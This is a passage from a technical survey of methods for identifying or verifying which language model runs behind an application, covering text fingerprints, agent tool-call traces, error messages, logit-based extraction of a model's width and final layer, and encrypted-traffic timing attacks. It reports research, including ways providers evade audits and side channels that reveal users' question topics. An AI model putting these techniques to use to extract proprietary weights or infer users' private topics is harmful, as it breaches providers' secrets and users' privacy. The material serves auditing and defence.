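They measured the result by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random matching pair scores higher than a random non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The network reached 0.77 from one pair of conversations and 0.94 from 50. With one pair, it identified 37% of the true matches at a threshold that wrongly matched 9.5% of different agents. With 50, it identified 76% and wrongly matched 7.3%. Fifty conversations are easy to collect from a public chatbot, but a scammer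 may not stay for more than a few.

White and colleagues also tested the network on five airlines' public assistants. They removed the airline names, replaced destinations and flight details, and left out each assistant's first reply. The AUC was 0.87 for one pair and 0.93 for 50. This task was probably easier because the assistants may have differed in their models and company documents as well as their prompts. On conversations with suspected scammers, the AUC was 0.96, but it fell to 0.81 after they removed messages that the same scammer had repeated.

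Matching could help a customer notice that a service has changed since last month, but it wouldn't show whether the vendor had replaced the model or the operator had rewritten the instructions.

### Checking for one suspected model

A company that suspects someone of running its model without permission needs to know only whether the hidden model is its own, not which model on a list it is. This is verification, which, unlike identification, does not reveal which model the application uses if the answer is no.

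Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues designed an early method for this in *TRAP* (2024). They first asked models for a random four-digit number. Three models always gave the same obvious number, so the question could not distinguish them. Llama-2-13B-chat always gave a less common number, but that number changed with the system prompt.

TRAP therefore adds an apparently meaningless string of text to the request. An optimisation program uses the suspected model's weights to adjust this string until that model reliably answers with a number chosen in advance. Other models should still answer roughly at random. The program excludes digits and number-related words from the string because another model might otherwise read the answer from it. For Llama-2-7B-chat, this reduced false matches from 3.82% to 0.13%.

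With four-digit numbers, the three targeted models gave the chosen answer between 95.2% and 100% of the time, while other models gave it at most 0.2% of the time. Each check takes a single message. Longer numbers make an accidental match less likely but are harder to produce reliably. With five digits, Llama-2-7B-chat gave the chosen answer only 76.8% of the time.

Even a very low false-match rate matters when few applications use the suspected model. Suppose the owner checks 1,000 applications and ten of them run the model. At the rates for Llama-2-7B-chat, TRAP would find nine or ten of these and wrongly flag about two of the other 990, so roughly one accusation in six would be false. A second message with a different string and number would remove most of these false matches if errors on the two messages were independent.

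Only someone with the model's weights can create the string, so an outsider cannot use TRAP to check for GPT-5. Some system prompts also prevent the model from giving the chosen answer. Because the string looks nothing like normal language, a filter for improbable text could block it.

### Updated models and their descendants

An update can make verification fail because TRAP depends on a fragile response in one particular set of weights. A string that worked on the 7-billion-parameter version of a model never produced the chosen number on the 13-billion-parameter version. Gubri and colleagues showed that TRAP tolerates ordinary changes in sampling settings, but they did not test it on a model that had been trained further. After such an update, a negative result could mean that the application uses an unrelated model or a newer version of the suspected one. The owner would need to make a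 new string for each version.

An owner worried about copying may want to know whether the hidden model descends from theirs, even if someone has modified it. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a test for this. (Krishna and Jain's study of false identities is a separate work with the same name.) The name refers to how scholars trace manuscripts. If two copies share the same unusual variants, one probably descends from the other or both descend from a common source.

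The tool looks for multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives the same wrong answer. A right answer would be weak evidence of copying, since many models give it. The tool also discards questions if the original only weakly prefers its wrong answer, or if an unrelated model often makes the same mistake. It then asks the suspected copy the 40 best questions, each with its four options in four different orders, in case the model favours the first option or a certain letter. The score is the share of these 160 answers that match the original's mistakes.

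In one example, the instruction-following version of Qwen-2.5-7B matched the original on 39 of 40 choices, while a model from the later Qwen3 series matched it on ten. Across 770 pairs of models, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed descendants, the test reached an AUC of 0.967. At a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8% of the related ones. System prompts, retrieval and sampling settings weakened it only slightly.

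The tester needs the original model's token probabilities to choose the questions. The researchers also assume the suspected provider does not try to evade the test. They drew the questions from a public exam set, so a provider could train its copy to answer them differently. The camping shop's assistant might also refuse to answer 160 exam questions, since its instructions probably limit it to camping.

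*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for inheritance, but does so by making small changes to each question and checking whether the two models' answers change in similar ways.

### Customers who check what they bought

A customer who pays for a named model through an API receives only text, and the provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can also mix answers from both models, or recognise test questions and use the real model for those.

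Poor results are a reason to suspect that a reseller has substituted another model, but they don't prove it, because performance can differ for other reasons. In a study of unofficial resellers, Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of three resellers. A good result also doesn't guarantee that the reseller will use the same model the following week.

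*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an audit designed to resemble ordinary use, so that the provider is less likely to recognise it as a test. The audit uses natural questions and sends each one only once.

A provider that substitutes only some of its answers is harder to detect. Honest providers also change a model's output, for example by using a different temperature or adding a system prompt, so a strict test may flag them too. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, relies on the fact that an honest provider's settings shift all the answers together, while occasional substitution leaves individual answers that don't fit.

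The customer runs a copy of the advertised model and uses it to score each answer the provider returned:

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

*s<sub>t</sub>* measures how improbable the answer's *t*-th token is under the advertised model, and *H<sub>t</sub>* and *σ<sub>t</sub>²* are the mean and variance of *s<sub>t</sub>* expected at that position. A high *z* means that the advertised model was unlikely to write the answer. The test first finds the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch are centred on zero, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest provider would plausibly produce.

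The company tested this on 26 apparently honest services offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every service. When a cheaper model supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, including the rank-based one, detected nothing when the substitution rate was 10%, after the company had adapted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings.

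The exceptions all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. In one setting, the test almost never detected this substitute, even when it supplied a quarter of the answers. This is a serious gap because an older version of the same model is a natural choice for a provider who wants to cheat. The test also needs the advertised model's weights, so it cannot be used on most commercial models. For hosted services, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show.

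### Why the results cannot be ranked

The designs answer different questions and need different amounts of access:

| Design | Question | Candidates | Messages to the target | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Which model is it? | 42 | 8 | 95.3% correct | Fixed probes; long system prompts |
| *AdaptPrint* | Which model is it? | 27 | 6 | 80.6% correct | Depends on question quality |
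| Bhardwaj and Mishra | Which model is it? | 14 | Up to 10 responses | 86.5% correct | Assumes one model per application |
| White and colleagues, attribution | Which base model is it? | 6 | One short conversation | 98% correct | Needs many labelled conversations |
| White and colleagues, matching | Is it the same agent? | None | 1 or 50 conversations per agent | AUC 0.77 or 0.94 | Weak with few conversations |
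| Gubri and colleagues | Is it exactly this model? | 1 | 1 | 95–100% found, at most 0.2% false matches | Needs weights; some system prompts defeat it |
| Zhang, Safronov and Martin | Does it descend from this model? | 1 | 160 | AUC 0.967 | Needs the original's token probabilities |
| *API-TAIL* | Is it always the advertised model? | 1 | 200 | At least 69% found in 13 of 16 settings | Needs weights; can miss an older release |

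The 98% for attribution is not directly comparable with LLMmap's 95.3%, because a random guess is right 17% of the time among attribution's six models but only 2% of the time among LLMmap's 42. The AUC of 0.77 measures how well the scores separate the pairs before anyone chooses a threshold, so it does not mean that 77% of the decisions are correct.

The test conditions matter at least as much. LLMmap's accuracy was 95.3% in its developers' test, 74.4% in Bhardwaj and Mishra's, and 36.6% in AdaptPrint's. The three tests used different models and system prompts.

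Zhang, Safronov and Martin used LLMmap to test whether one model was descended from another, which it was not designed to do, and its average AUC was 0.665. The AUC was 0.85 when the original model had been trained to follow instructions, and 0.48, no better than guessing, when it had not. In the second case, the original received plain text while many of the suspected copies received the same questions in a chat format. Another older method also did very badly under this mismatch, but its AUC reached 0.988 when every model received plain text, slightly above the new tool's 0.965.

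## AgentTrace: identifying the model from its tool calls

The methods described so far compare text that a model wrote, but an agent may show an observer very little text. When a model uses a tool, some serving software returns only the tool call. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 82.8% of commercial agent platforms show tool calls but hide the model's reasoning.

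The agent's actions can still identify the model. Each vendor trains its models to use tools with its own examples and methods, so the models develop different habits. Two models may fix a bug the same way, but only one tests the program afterwards. Models also differ in how they format a tool's arguments, which steps they take first, how often they retry and what they change after an error. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) deliberately causes such errors and identifies the model from how it repairs them.

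### The agent and its trace

Zhao and colleagues describe an agent as four parts:

$$A=\langle M,P,T,O\rangle$$

*M* is the model, *P* its instructions, *T* its tools, and *O* the orchestration, which includes the parser that reads each tool call, the checks on its arguments and the rules for retrying. *T* and *O* together make up most of what this report calls the harness. The observer wants *M* and sees only a trace:

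$$\tau=[(a_1,o_1),\dots,(a_L,o_L)]$$

Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the argument the model wrote in its *t*-th tool call, and *o<sub>t</sub>* is the result, either success or a particular type of error.

The method is meant for an auditor who suspects that a service advertised as GPT-4o is secretly running a cheaper model. The auditor gives the agent its task and can read the tool arguments. The harness stays the same, but the model behind it may change. The camping shop's customer usually has less access, unless the shop's plugin exposes its tool calls.

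An invented example shows what a trace can reveal. A shop's assistant searches for products by sending arguments in JSON, a strict format that puts text in quotation marks. A customer asks for a 7" steel peg, and the inch sign looks like a closing quotation mark.

| Call | Model A's argument | Result | Model B's argument | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `{"name": "7" steel peg"}` | Format error | `{"name": "7" steel peg"}` | Format error |
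| 2 | `{"name": "7"}` | Not a full product name | `{"name": "7\" steel peg"}` | Success |
| 3 | `{"name": "peg"}` | Not a full product name | | |

Both models make the same mistake at first. Model A then shortens the name twice, while model B adds a backslash, which makes the parser treat the inch sign as part of the text.

### How AgentTrace causes and scores failures

AgentTrace relies on differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Zhao and colleagues search for strings that some models copy badly because their tokenizers cut them in awkward places. A bad copy may contain a stray space or line break, which would be harmless in a sentence but makes a strict parser reject the call. To compare two tokenizers on one string, they use

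$$D(i,j)=1-\frac{|B_i\cap B_j|}{|B_i\cup B_j|}$$

where *B<sub>i</sub>* is the set of places at which model *i*'s tokenizer cuts the string. *D* is 0 if both tokenizers cut in the same places and 1 if they share no cuts. The search repeatedly alters candidate strings and keeps those that the advertised model usually copies correctly, that the possible substitutes often get wrong, and on which the tokenizers disagree.

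The auditor then instructs the agent to copy each string exactly into a tool argument. If the call fails, the harness returns the error to the model, which tries again until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

Before the audit, Zhao and colleagues record how often each candidate model fails in a particular way and what it does next. They treat the repairs as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before it and, in this case, on the initial result *E*:

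$$P(\tau\mid M)=P(E\mid M)\,P(r_1\mid E,M)\prod_{t=2}^{L-1}P(r_t\mid r_{t-1},E,M)$$

Suppose that after a format error, model A repairs the call by shortening the argument 60% of the time, and after shortening it once, does so again 50% of the time. For model B, the figures are 15% and 20%. Two shortenings in a row then have a probability of 0.30 under model A and 0.03 under model B, so this trace favours A by ten to one. AgentTrace takes the logarithm of each trace's probability, divides it by the number of repairs so that a long loop of repairs doesn't dominate the result, and adds up the scores from all the probes. If the first call succeeds, there are no repairs to score, so only the success counts.

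### What the repairs add

The six candidates were GPT-4o, Mistral-7B, and two sizes each of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion). All six ran in the same harness, built with the LangChain library, and had three tools with strict input rules. The system prompt told every substitute to claim to be GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues made 100 probes, used 50 to record the models' typical behavior, and kept the other 50 for the test.

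AgentTrace identified the right model 96.0% of the time with 50 probes, 92.8% with ten, 86.5% with five and 65.2% with one. A classifier based on writing style was right only 29.6% of the time, because it mistook most of the substitute models for GPT-4o, which they had been instructed to impersonate.

The result of the first call alone gave 66.8% accuracy. It could not separate the two Llama models or the two Qwen models, because models in the same family share a tokenizer and tended to fail in the same way. Always identifying the family and guessing between the two sizes would give 66.7%, so this is probably close to what happened. Adding the repairs raised accuracy to 93% for the Llama pair and 97% for the Qwen pair. In a typical case, the smaller Llama truncated the argument and its retries kept failing, while the larger one corrected the formatting.

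The order of the repairs matters too. Overall accuracy fell to 77.0% when Zhao and colleagues counted each type of repair but ignored the order. It fell to 84.5% when they instead left tokenizer differences out of the search for probes. Across the probes, the correlation between tokenizer distance and the difference in failure rates was 0.54, so tokenizers explain only some of the failures.

The test was small, and the candidate models are all several generations old. There were only 50 test probes, so at the largest budget all 100 trials per model used the same 50. At the low temperature of 0.1, many of those trials were probably nearly identical. Accuracy stayed above 94% under three system prompts, but an operator could weaken the signal by adding software that removes invisible characters or rewrites every argument into valid JSON. A newer model that copies the strings correctly would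 also leave no repairs to analyse.

### Coding tasks and choices between tools

An auditor can also learn about the model from an agent that makes no formatting errors. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents LIDAR, which identifies the model behind a coding agent from how the agent carries out small programming tasks. The auditor sets the tasks, runs the harness on their own computer while the model runs remotely, and records the commands, file changes, test results and messages.

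There are three tasks, each in two versions:

- The agent fixes a bug. One version leaves it to the agent whether to test the result, and the other tells it to run a test.
- The agent runs a test before fixing a bug. In one version the test runs normally, and in the other the first attempt fails because of a temporary fault.
- The agent changes a function according to a written specification. In one version the supplied tests agree with the specification, and in the other one of them contradicts it.

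LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements, such as whether the agent ran a test after its last edit. It compares them with 15 earlier sets from each candidate model and gives less weight to differences that also occur between runs of the same model. On one bug, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 also reread the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests.

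Pasquini and colleagues describe LIDAR as covering 36 models and two harnesses, but they are probably describing an earlier version. The current paper covers 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and three harnesses. Accuracy was 91.4% in OpenCode, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent. LLMmap scored between 44.6% and 56.7% through the same harnesses. The task with the contradictory test was the most useful. In one comparison, removing it lowered average accuracy from 95.1% to 88.2%.

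LIDAR was less reliable when the target could be a model outside its database. It correctly accepted and named 71% to 76% of samples from known models, and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from unknown models.

AgentProv uses a simpler kind of action. The auditor sends a request along with several tools that could all do the job, for example three calendar tools, and records which one the model picks. The order of the tools is random and their descriptions are equally long. With 20 such situations and 50 requests for each, the auditor obtains a list *φ* of how often the model made each choice. The test statistic is the squared distance between the list from a trusted copy of the advertised model and the list from the service:

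$$T=\lVert\varphi_{\text{trusted}}-\varphi_{\text{service}}\rVert^2$$

To find out how large *T* could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the labels "trusted" and "service" 1,000 times and recalculates *T* each time. The service fails if the real *T* exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. Like TRAP, AgentProv is a form of verification.

The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. To see how it handled hidden system prompts, Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested five models under three system messages, which made 15 comparisons in which the model had not changed. AgentProv raised one false alarm, on a small Gemma model that began to format its tool calls differently under the longest message. Two tests that compare text raised eight and ten.

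A dishonest provider can evade AgentProv by using the real model for some requests. When GPT-4o-mini stood in for GPT-4o, the test no longer detected the substitution once GPT-4o handled half of the requests. Imitation worked less well, as a small Qwen model trained to copy a larger one's choices passed the test in situations from its training but failed in new ones.

### Websites and services that an agent visits

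A website's owner can record what an agent does on the page but doesn't set its task. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models that answered questions using Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and the time between them. The script had no access to the model's text, and the researchers assumed that the site's owner already knew the visitor was an agent.

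The paper measures results by F1, a score that combines the share of a model's sessions the classifier identified with how often it was right when it named that model. The headline F1 of 96% is for the most recognisable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The average F1 across all 14 models was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks. The classifier also needed fairly long sessions. Its average F1 was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

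Timing was the strongest evidence of which model was acting. Random delays between actions made the classifier much less accurate, but Lugoloobi and colleagues restored most of its accuracy by retraining it on delayed sessions, which made it rely more on where the agents clicked and which keys they used.

A service can learn more if it also asks the agent questions. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) disguises these questions as a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors. For example, when a user asks an agent for the weather, the weather service first presents multiple-choice questions that have no right answer, and sees only the options the agent submits. When asked to choose one of six African animals, GPT-5.6-Luna picked the giraffe in all 20 trials, Kimi-K2.6 always picked the lion, and Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant 18 times.

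With ten questions, CAPTA identified 99.0% of targets among 25 models. When Yan and colleagues asked the same models for their names, only 20 of 250 answers gave the exact version. They also tested seven of the models inside four widely used agents, none of which refused to answer. CAPTA's accuracy in these agents was 94.1% with ten answers and 99.7% with 30.

### Does the signal come from the model or the harness?

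In each of these experiments, the researchers ran different models in the same harness, so the harness alone can't explain why the models behaved differently. But a model's habits may be recognisable only in that harness. The table shows who controls the task in each design and whether anyone has used a fingerprint from one harness to identify the model in another.

| Design | Who sets the task | What the observer sees | Same fingerprint in another harness |
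|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrace | The auditor | Tool arguments, successes and errors | Not tested |
| LIDAR | The auditor | Commands, edits, test results and messages | Not tested |
| AgentProv | The auditor | Which of several equivalent tools the model picks | Not tested, but held up under most changes of system prompt |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | The agent's user | Clicks, scrolling, keys and timing | Close to random guessing |
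| CAPTA | The agent's user, with questions from the service | Chosen options | 94.1% correct with 10 answers, 99.7% with 30 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested the question most directly, using two harnesses. Their main one, Midscene.js, shows the model only screenshots of a page, while Browser Use also provides the page's HTML text. A classifier trained on sessions from one harness did little better than chance on sessions from the other. When it was trained on sessions from both, its average F1 was between 74% and 81%. So the model affects the agent's behavior in each harness, but the classifier has to learn that effect separately for each one. Studies that distinguish complete products, such as ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, are therefore hard to interpret, because each product has its own harness.

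Changing the task can similarly reduce a classifier's performance. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions reached an average F1 of 41% on a second set, compared with 75% for a classifier trained on the second set. For Qwen3.5-27B, F1 fell from 97% to 2%, although the harness and the website were the same.

CAPTA, by contrast, identified models in all four agents using one set of fingerprints collected outside them. This probably worked because a harness strongly influences how an agent clicks and how long it waits, but has much less influence on which animal the model prefers. With ten answers, CAPTA recognised Claude Sonnet 5 only 67.1% of the time in the agent OpenClaw, compared with 90% or more in the other three. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, and Yan and colleagues suspect that this changed the model's choices. With 30 answers, recognition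 in OpenClaw rose to 96.5%.

AgentProv offers some evidence that tool preferences come from the model's own training. Three of the 36 models had received the same additional training, Hermes, on top of different base models. Each one's tool choices remained closer to its base model's than to those of the other two Hermes models. AgentProv made all of these comparisons without a full agent harness, so they don't show what would happen inside one.

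Changing the harness could greatly affect AgentTrace, because the model's repairs depend on the error messages it receives. If a harness ended the session after one failure, only the first result would remain, which identified the model's family but not its size. LIDAR's developers chose their settings using OpenCode and OpenHands and applied them unchanged to mini-swe-agent, but they collected new reference runs there. This shows that the procedure works in a third harness, but not whether fingerprints collected in one harness would work in another.

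The model's servers may also be a source of the signal, at least for timing. Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the serving software for three open models and could still identify them, but they didn't vary the hardware or its location. A vendor that moved a model to faster machines might therefore change its timing fingerprint without changing the model.

An auditor who runs the harness can keep it fixed and collect reference runs in it, so a fingerprint of the model and harness together is good enough. A website's owner usually doesn't know which harness a visitor uses and would need example sessions for each likely pairing of model and harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues spent about three days collecting their sessions and $2,890 on access to the commercial models.

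## What error messages, token probabilities and response times reveal

The methods described so far infer the model from what it writes or does. A deployed system also exposes other data, such as error messages, token probabilities and the time each part of an answer takes to arrive.

Different outsiders see different parts of this data. An API customer sends requests straight to the company that hosts the model. A visitor to a chat page reaches only the operator's server. An eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, can record the size and timing of encrypted packets but can't read them.

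| | API customer | Visitor to a chat page | Eavesdropper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages | Visible | Visible if the operator's server passes them on | Hidden by encryption |
| Token probabilities | Visible if the provider offers them | Rarely visible | Hidden by encryption |
| Gaps between tokens | Visible | Visible if the page displays answers as they are written | Visible as gaps between packets |
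| Delays that depend on a cache | Visible | Visible, but blurred by the operator's own server | Visible, but the eavesdropper can't choose the prompts |

### Error messages

Every reply from a web server includes a three-digit status code. Help Net Security's *AIMap*, an article about a scanner of that name, explains how outsiders can use these codes to classify an exposed model server. If a request for the list of models returns 200 (success), the server requires no authentication. A 401 or 403 means that the owner has restricted access, and a header in the reply can show whether the server requires a password, an API key or another credential.

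Some software also returns a sentence containing its own name, including Ollama, a program for running open models, and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests on to models from different vendors. The format of a reply is weaker evidence, because many programs copy OpenAI's format so that existing applications can use them. An error in that format may come from an open model on a rented machine. In May 2026 the scanner could not tell four such programs apart, including llama.cpp and LM Studio.

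The text of an error is often more informative than its format, as with the 13 shops whose quota messages named OpenAI. Errors about length can also narrow down the model. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once, and an API typically rejects a longer request with a message that gives the limit. If the shop's server passes this message on, the tent customer can rule out models with smaller windows, but not larger ones, because a host may set a lower limit than the model supports. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a comparison of companies that host open models, used a service's observed limit wherever it differed from the published one.

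Some of these messages also give the size of the rejected request. If the total was 131,400 tokens and the customer's text accounts for 130,000, the other 1,400 came from the shop's instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved documents. To do this subtraction, she has to count her own tokens with the model's tokenizer.

Error messages can reveal whether a system has a filter separate from the model. A model writes its own refusals, but a separate filter may cause the API to return an error, sometimes with the category of forbidden content, such as violence. The timing of the error suggests where the filter is. An almost immediate error probably means that the filter checks requests before they reach the model. If the error cuts off a half-finished answer, the filter checks the output.

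The usual remedy is a generic error message. The shop's server logs the vendor's message privately and shows the customer the shop's own wording, with a reference number. This would have hidden the vendor's name in all 13 quota cases.

It also makes faults slower to fix. The customer can report only the reference number, and someone at the shop has to look it up to learn whether to pay a bill or shorten a prompt. A small shop may have nobody who reads the log, so its assistant could stay broken longer.

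Generic errors would cause more problems for an API provider, because its customers' programs react to specific errors. They wait and retry when the service is busy, and shorten the request when it is too long. If both cases produced the same error, the programs would keep retrying requests that can never succeed. An operator can avoid most of these problems by keeping a few plain categories, such as "too long" and "busy", and removing the vendor's name and the exact limits. In 2026, error messages still reveal these details wherever operators haven't removed them.

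### Token probabilities and the width of a model

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. The logits come from a simple multiplication:

$$z = Wh$$

Here *h*, the hidden vector, is a list of *d* numbers that the model has computed from the text so far. *W* is a fixed matrix with one row for each token and *d* columns, and *z* is the list of logits. The number *d*, called the model's width, is often a few thousand, while a vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. Wider models usually have more parameters, and vendors often keep the width secret.

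Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that an API customer could work out *d* from the logits. Suppose a model has only four tokens and a width of two. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1), and each vector becomes a column of four logits:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2\\2&1&-1\\3&4&1\\0&5&5\end{pmatrix}$$

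The customer sees only the matrix on the right. Its third column is the second minus the first, so the third prompt added nothing new. More prompts wouldn't either, because every column of logits is a weighted sum of the two columns of *W*. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can't be built from one another. Here the rank is two, the same as the width.

For a real model, the customer collects logits for more than *d* prompts and calculates the rank. Rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact mixture of the others, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point at which further columns added only rounding error. They tested six open models whose widths they knew. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768 because that model doesn't use all its dimensions.

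No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, which is useful for encouraging or suppressing particular words. A large bias *B* on four tokens pushed them into the top five alongside *R*, the token that would otherwise have come first. For each of the four, the customer could then calculate

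$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

where *y* is a returned log-probability. By repeating this with four new tokens at a time, the customer recovered the whole column, relative to the logit of *R*.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured five of its models that were available in January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of measuring the width | Cost of recovering *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
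| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The recovered matrices for ada and babbage were nearly exact, apart from a change of coordinates that the method can't determine. *W* is only the model's last layer, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

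The width alone is a poor fingerprint because unrelated models can share it. Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA 7B, two of the open models in the test, are both 4,096 wide. *W* is much more distinctive. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is always twice the first minus the second. Logits of (1, 1, 1, 1) break the first rule, so they must come from another model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta discovered the same leak independently. Their paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), proposes it as a signature that customers could use to audit a service and detect some kinds of model update.

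OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, to prevent it or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested forbidding requests that use both the bias and the log-probabilities. A customer could still adjust the bias until a chosen token overtakes the most likely one, and work out the gap between their logits from the size of the adjustment, but the attack would cost about ten times as much. Finlayson and colleagues didn't think providers needed to change anything, because customers gained more from being able to check a service than providers lost. They also noted that the more effective protections tend to remove useful features or be expensive to build.

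The original attack is now mostly of historical interest, but token probabilities still leak information where providers offer them. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), the 20 highest logits were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes the user had not asked about.

Customers can estimate token probabilities even when a provider hides them. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, repeatedly asked models in four languages for trivial one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and used the distribution of answers as a fingerprint. Each question requires only one output token. A flagship model that one company sells under its own brand was indistinguishable from an open Qwen model.

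These estimates are far too rough for the rank calculation, but they are accurate enough to compare how often models give particular answers across many questions. If a model gives an answer 30% of the time, an estimate from 100 repetitions will typically be four or five percentage points too high or too low. A visitor to the camping shop would have more trouble, because the assistant may refuse to answer and its low temperature leaves little variation to measure.

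### The gaps between streamed tokens

Many applications stream their answers, which means that they send each piece of text as soon as the model has written it. *Mirage* (2026) divides the total time for an answer of *N* tokens into two parts:

$$\text{total time} = \text{TTFT} + \sum_{i=2}^{N}\text{ITL}_i$$

Time to first token (TTFT) mostly reflects waiting in a queue and processing the prompt. Inter-token latency (ITL) is the gap before each later token.

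In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested whether the time gaps between tokens identify a model. They first ran 16 open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on the same graphics card. The average gap ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for the smallest Llama to 9.9 for the largest Gemma, and gaps varied very little within each model. On an ordinary processor, the same models took 20 to 140 milliseconds per token, so a timing fingerprint depends on the hardware as much as the model.

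This difference is much harder to detect over the internet. When the observer was on the same machine, Llama 3 8B averaged 7.0 milliseconds between packets and Mistral 7B averaged 6.3, with standard deviations of 0.7 or less. When the models ran in Qatar and the observer was in Sweden, the averages were 124 and 115 milliseconds, with standard deviations of more than 180. An observer would need roughly 8,000 packets from each model to be confident that the averages differed, even if network conditions stayed the same.

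Alhazbi and colleagues trained a neural network on 36 features of the traffic, such as how regular the gaps between packets were and how they related to packet size. They tested it on ten commercial models, accessed through the OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral websites. In the peer-reviewed version, they report a weighted F1 (an average that gives more weight to models with more data) of 85% on a different day, 74% from a different network and 71% through a VPN, which reroutes traffic through another location. The neural network mostly confused models from the same vendor with each other.

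These models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. The researchers also reached each model through its vendor's own website, so the network may have learned to recognise the vendor's servers. The camping shop's server would add its own delays and might collect several tokens before sending them on.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) obtained much higher accuracy by relying more on packet sizes. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models, 100 times each, and recorded only the size, direction and timing of the encrypted packets. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time, averaged across the ten. In a smaller test, timing alone gave 66.5% accuracy. Features of bursts, which are runs of packets travelling in the same direction, gave 94.2% alone. Accuracy was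 98.5% with five candidate models and 92.2% with 20.

The classifier could also separate two models built on the same Qwen3-14B architecture, one with extra training in scientific reasoning. However, part of the signal may come from the serving software rather than from how a model writes. The smallest burst in a reply was almost always the same size for a given model, and it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the software may add data that differs between models. For example, a field containing the model's name would make packets longer for models with longer names. An operator could remove such a field.

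The researchers ran all ten models on their own server, so the results don't show how well the method works on commercial services. Accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% when they wrapped each prompt in extra instructions, and a commercial service's hidden system prompt might have a similar effect.

The gaps between tokens depend on the content of an answer as well as on the model. Some services speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead and checking the guesses, so predictable text arrives faster. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) used this difference to tell, with 94.7% accuracy, whether someone had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) inferred the topic of a user's question from encrypted traffic across 28 models. Most eavesdroppers care more about the topic than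 the model's name, and the privacy risk has led some providers to add protections.

One protection is padding, which adds meaningless data to packets so that their sizes reveal less. *NetEcho* (2025) reports that Cloudflare padded all its traffic, while OpenAI and others padded only their web chat. Their APIs instead put varying numbers of tokens in each packet, which defeated attacks based on the length of individual tokens. Padding doesn't hide when packets are sent. A provider could hide that by sending text at fixed intervals, but users would wait longer.

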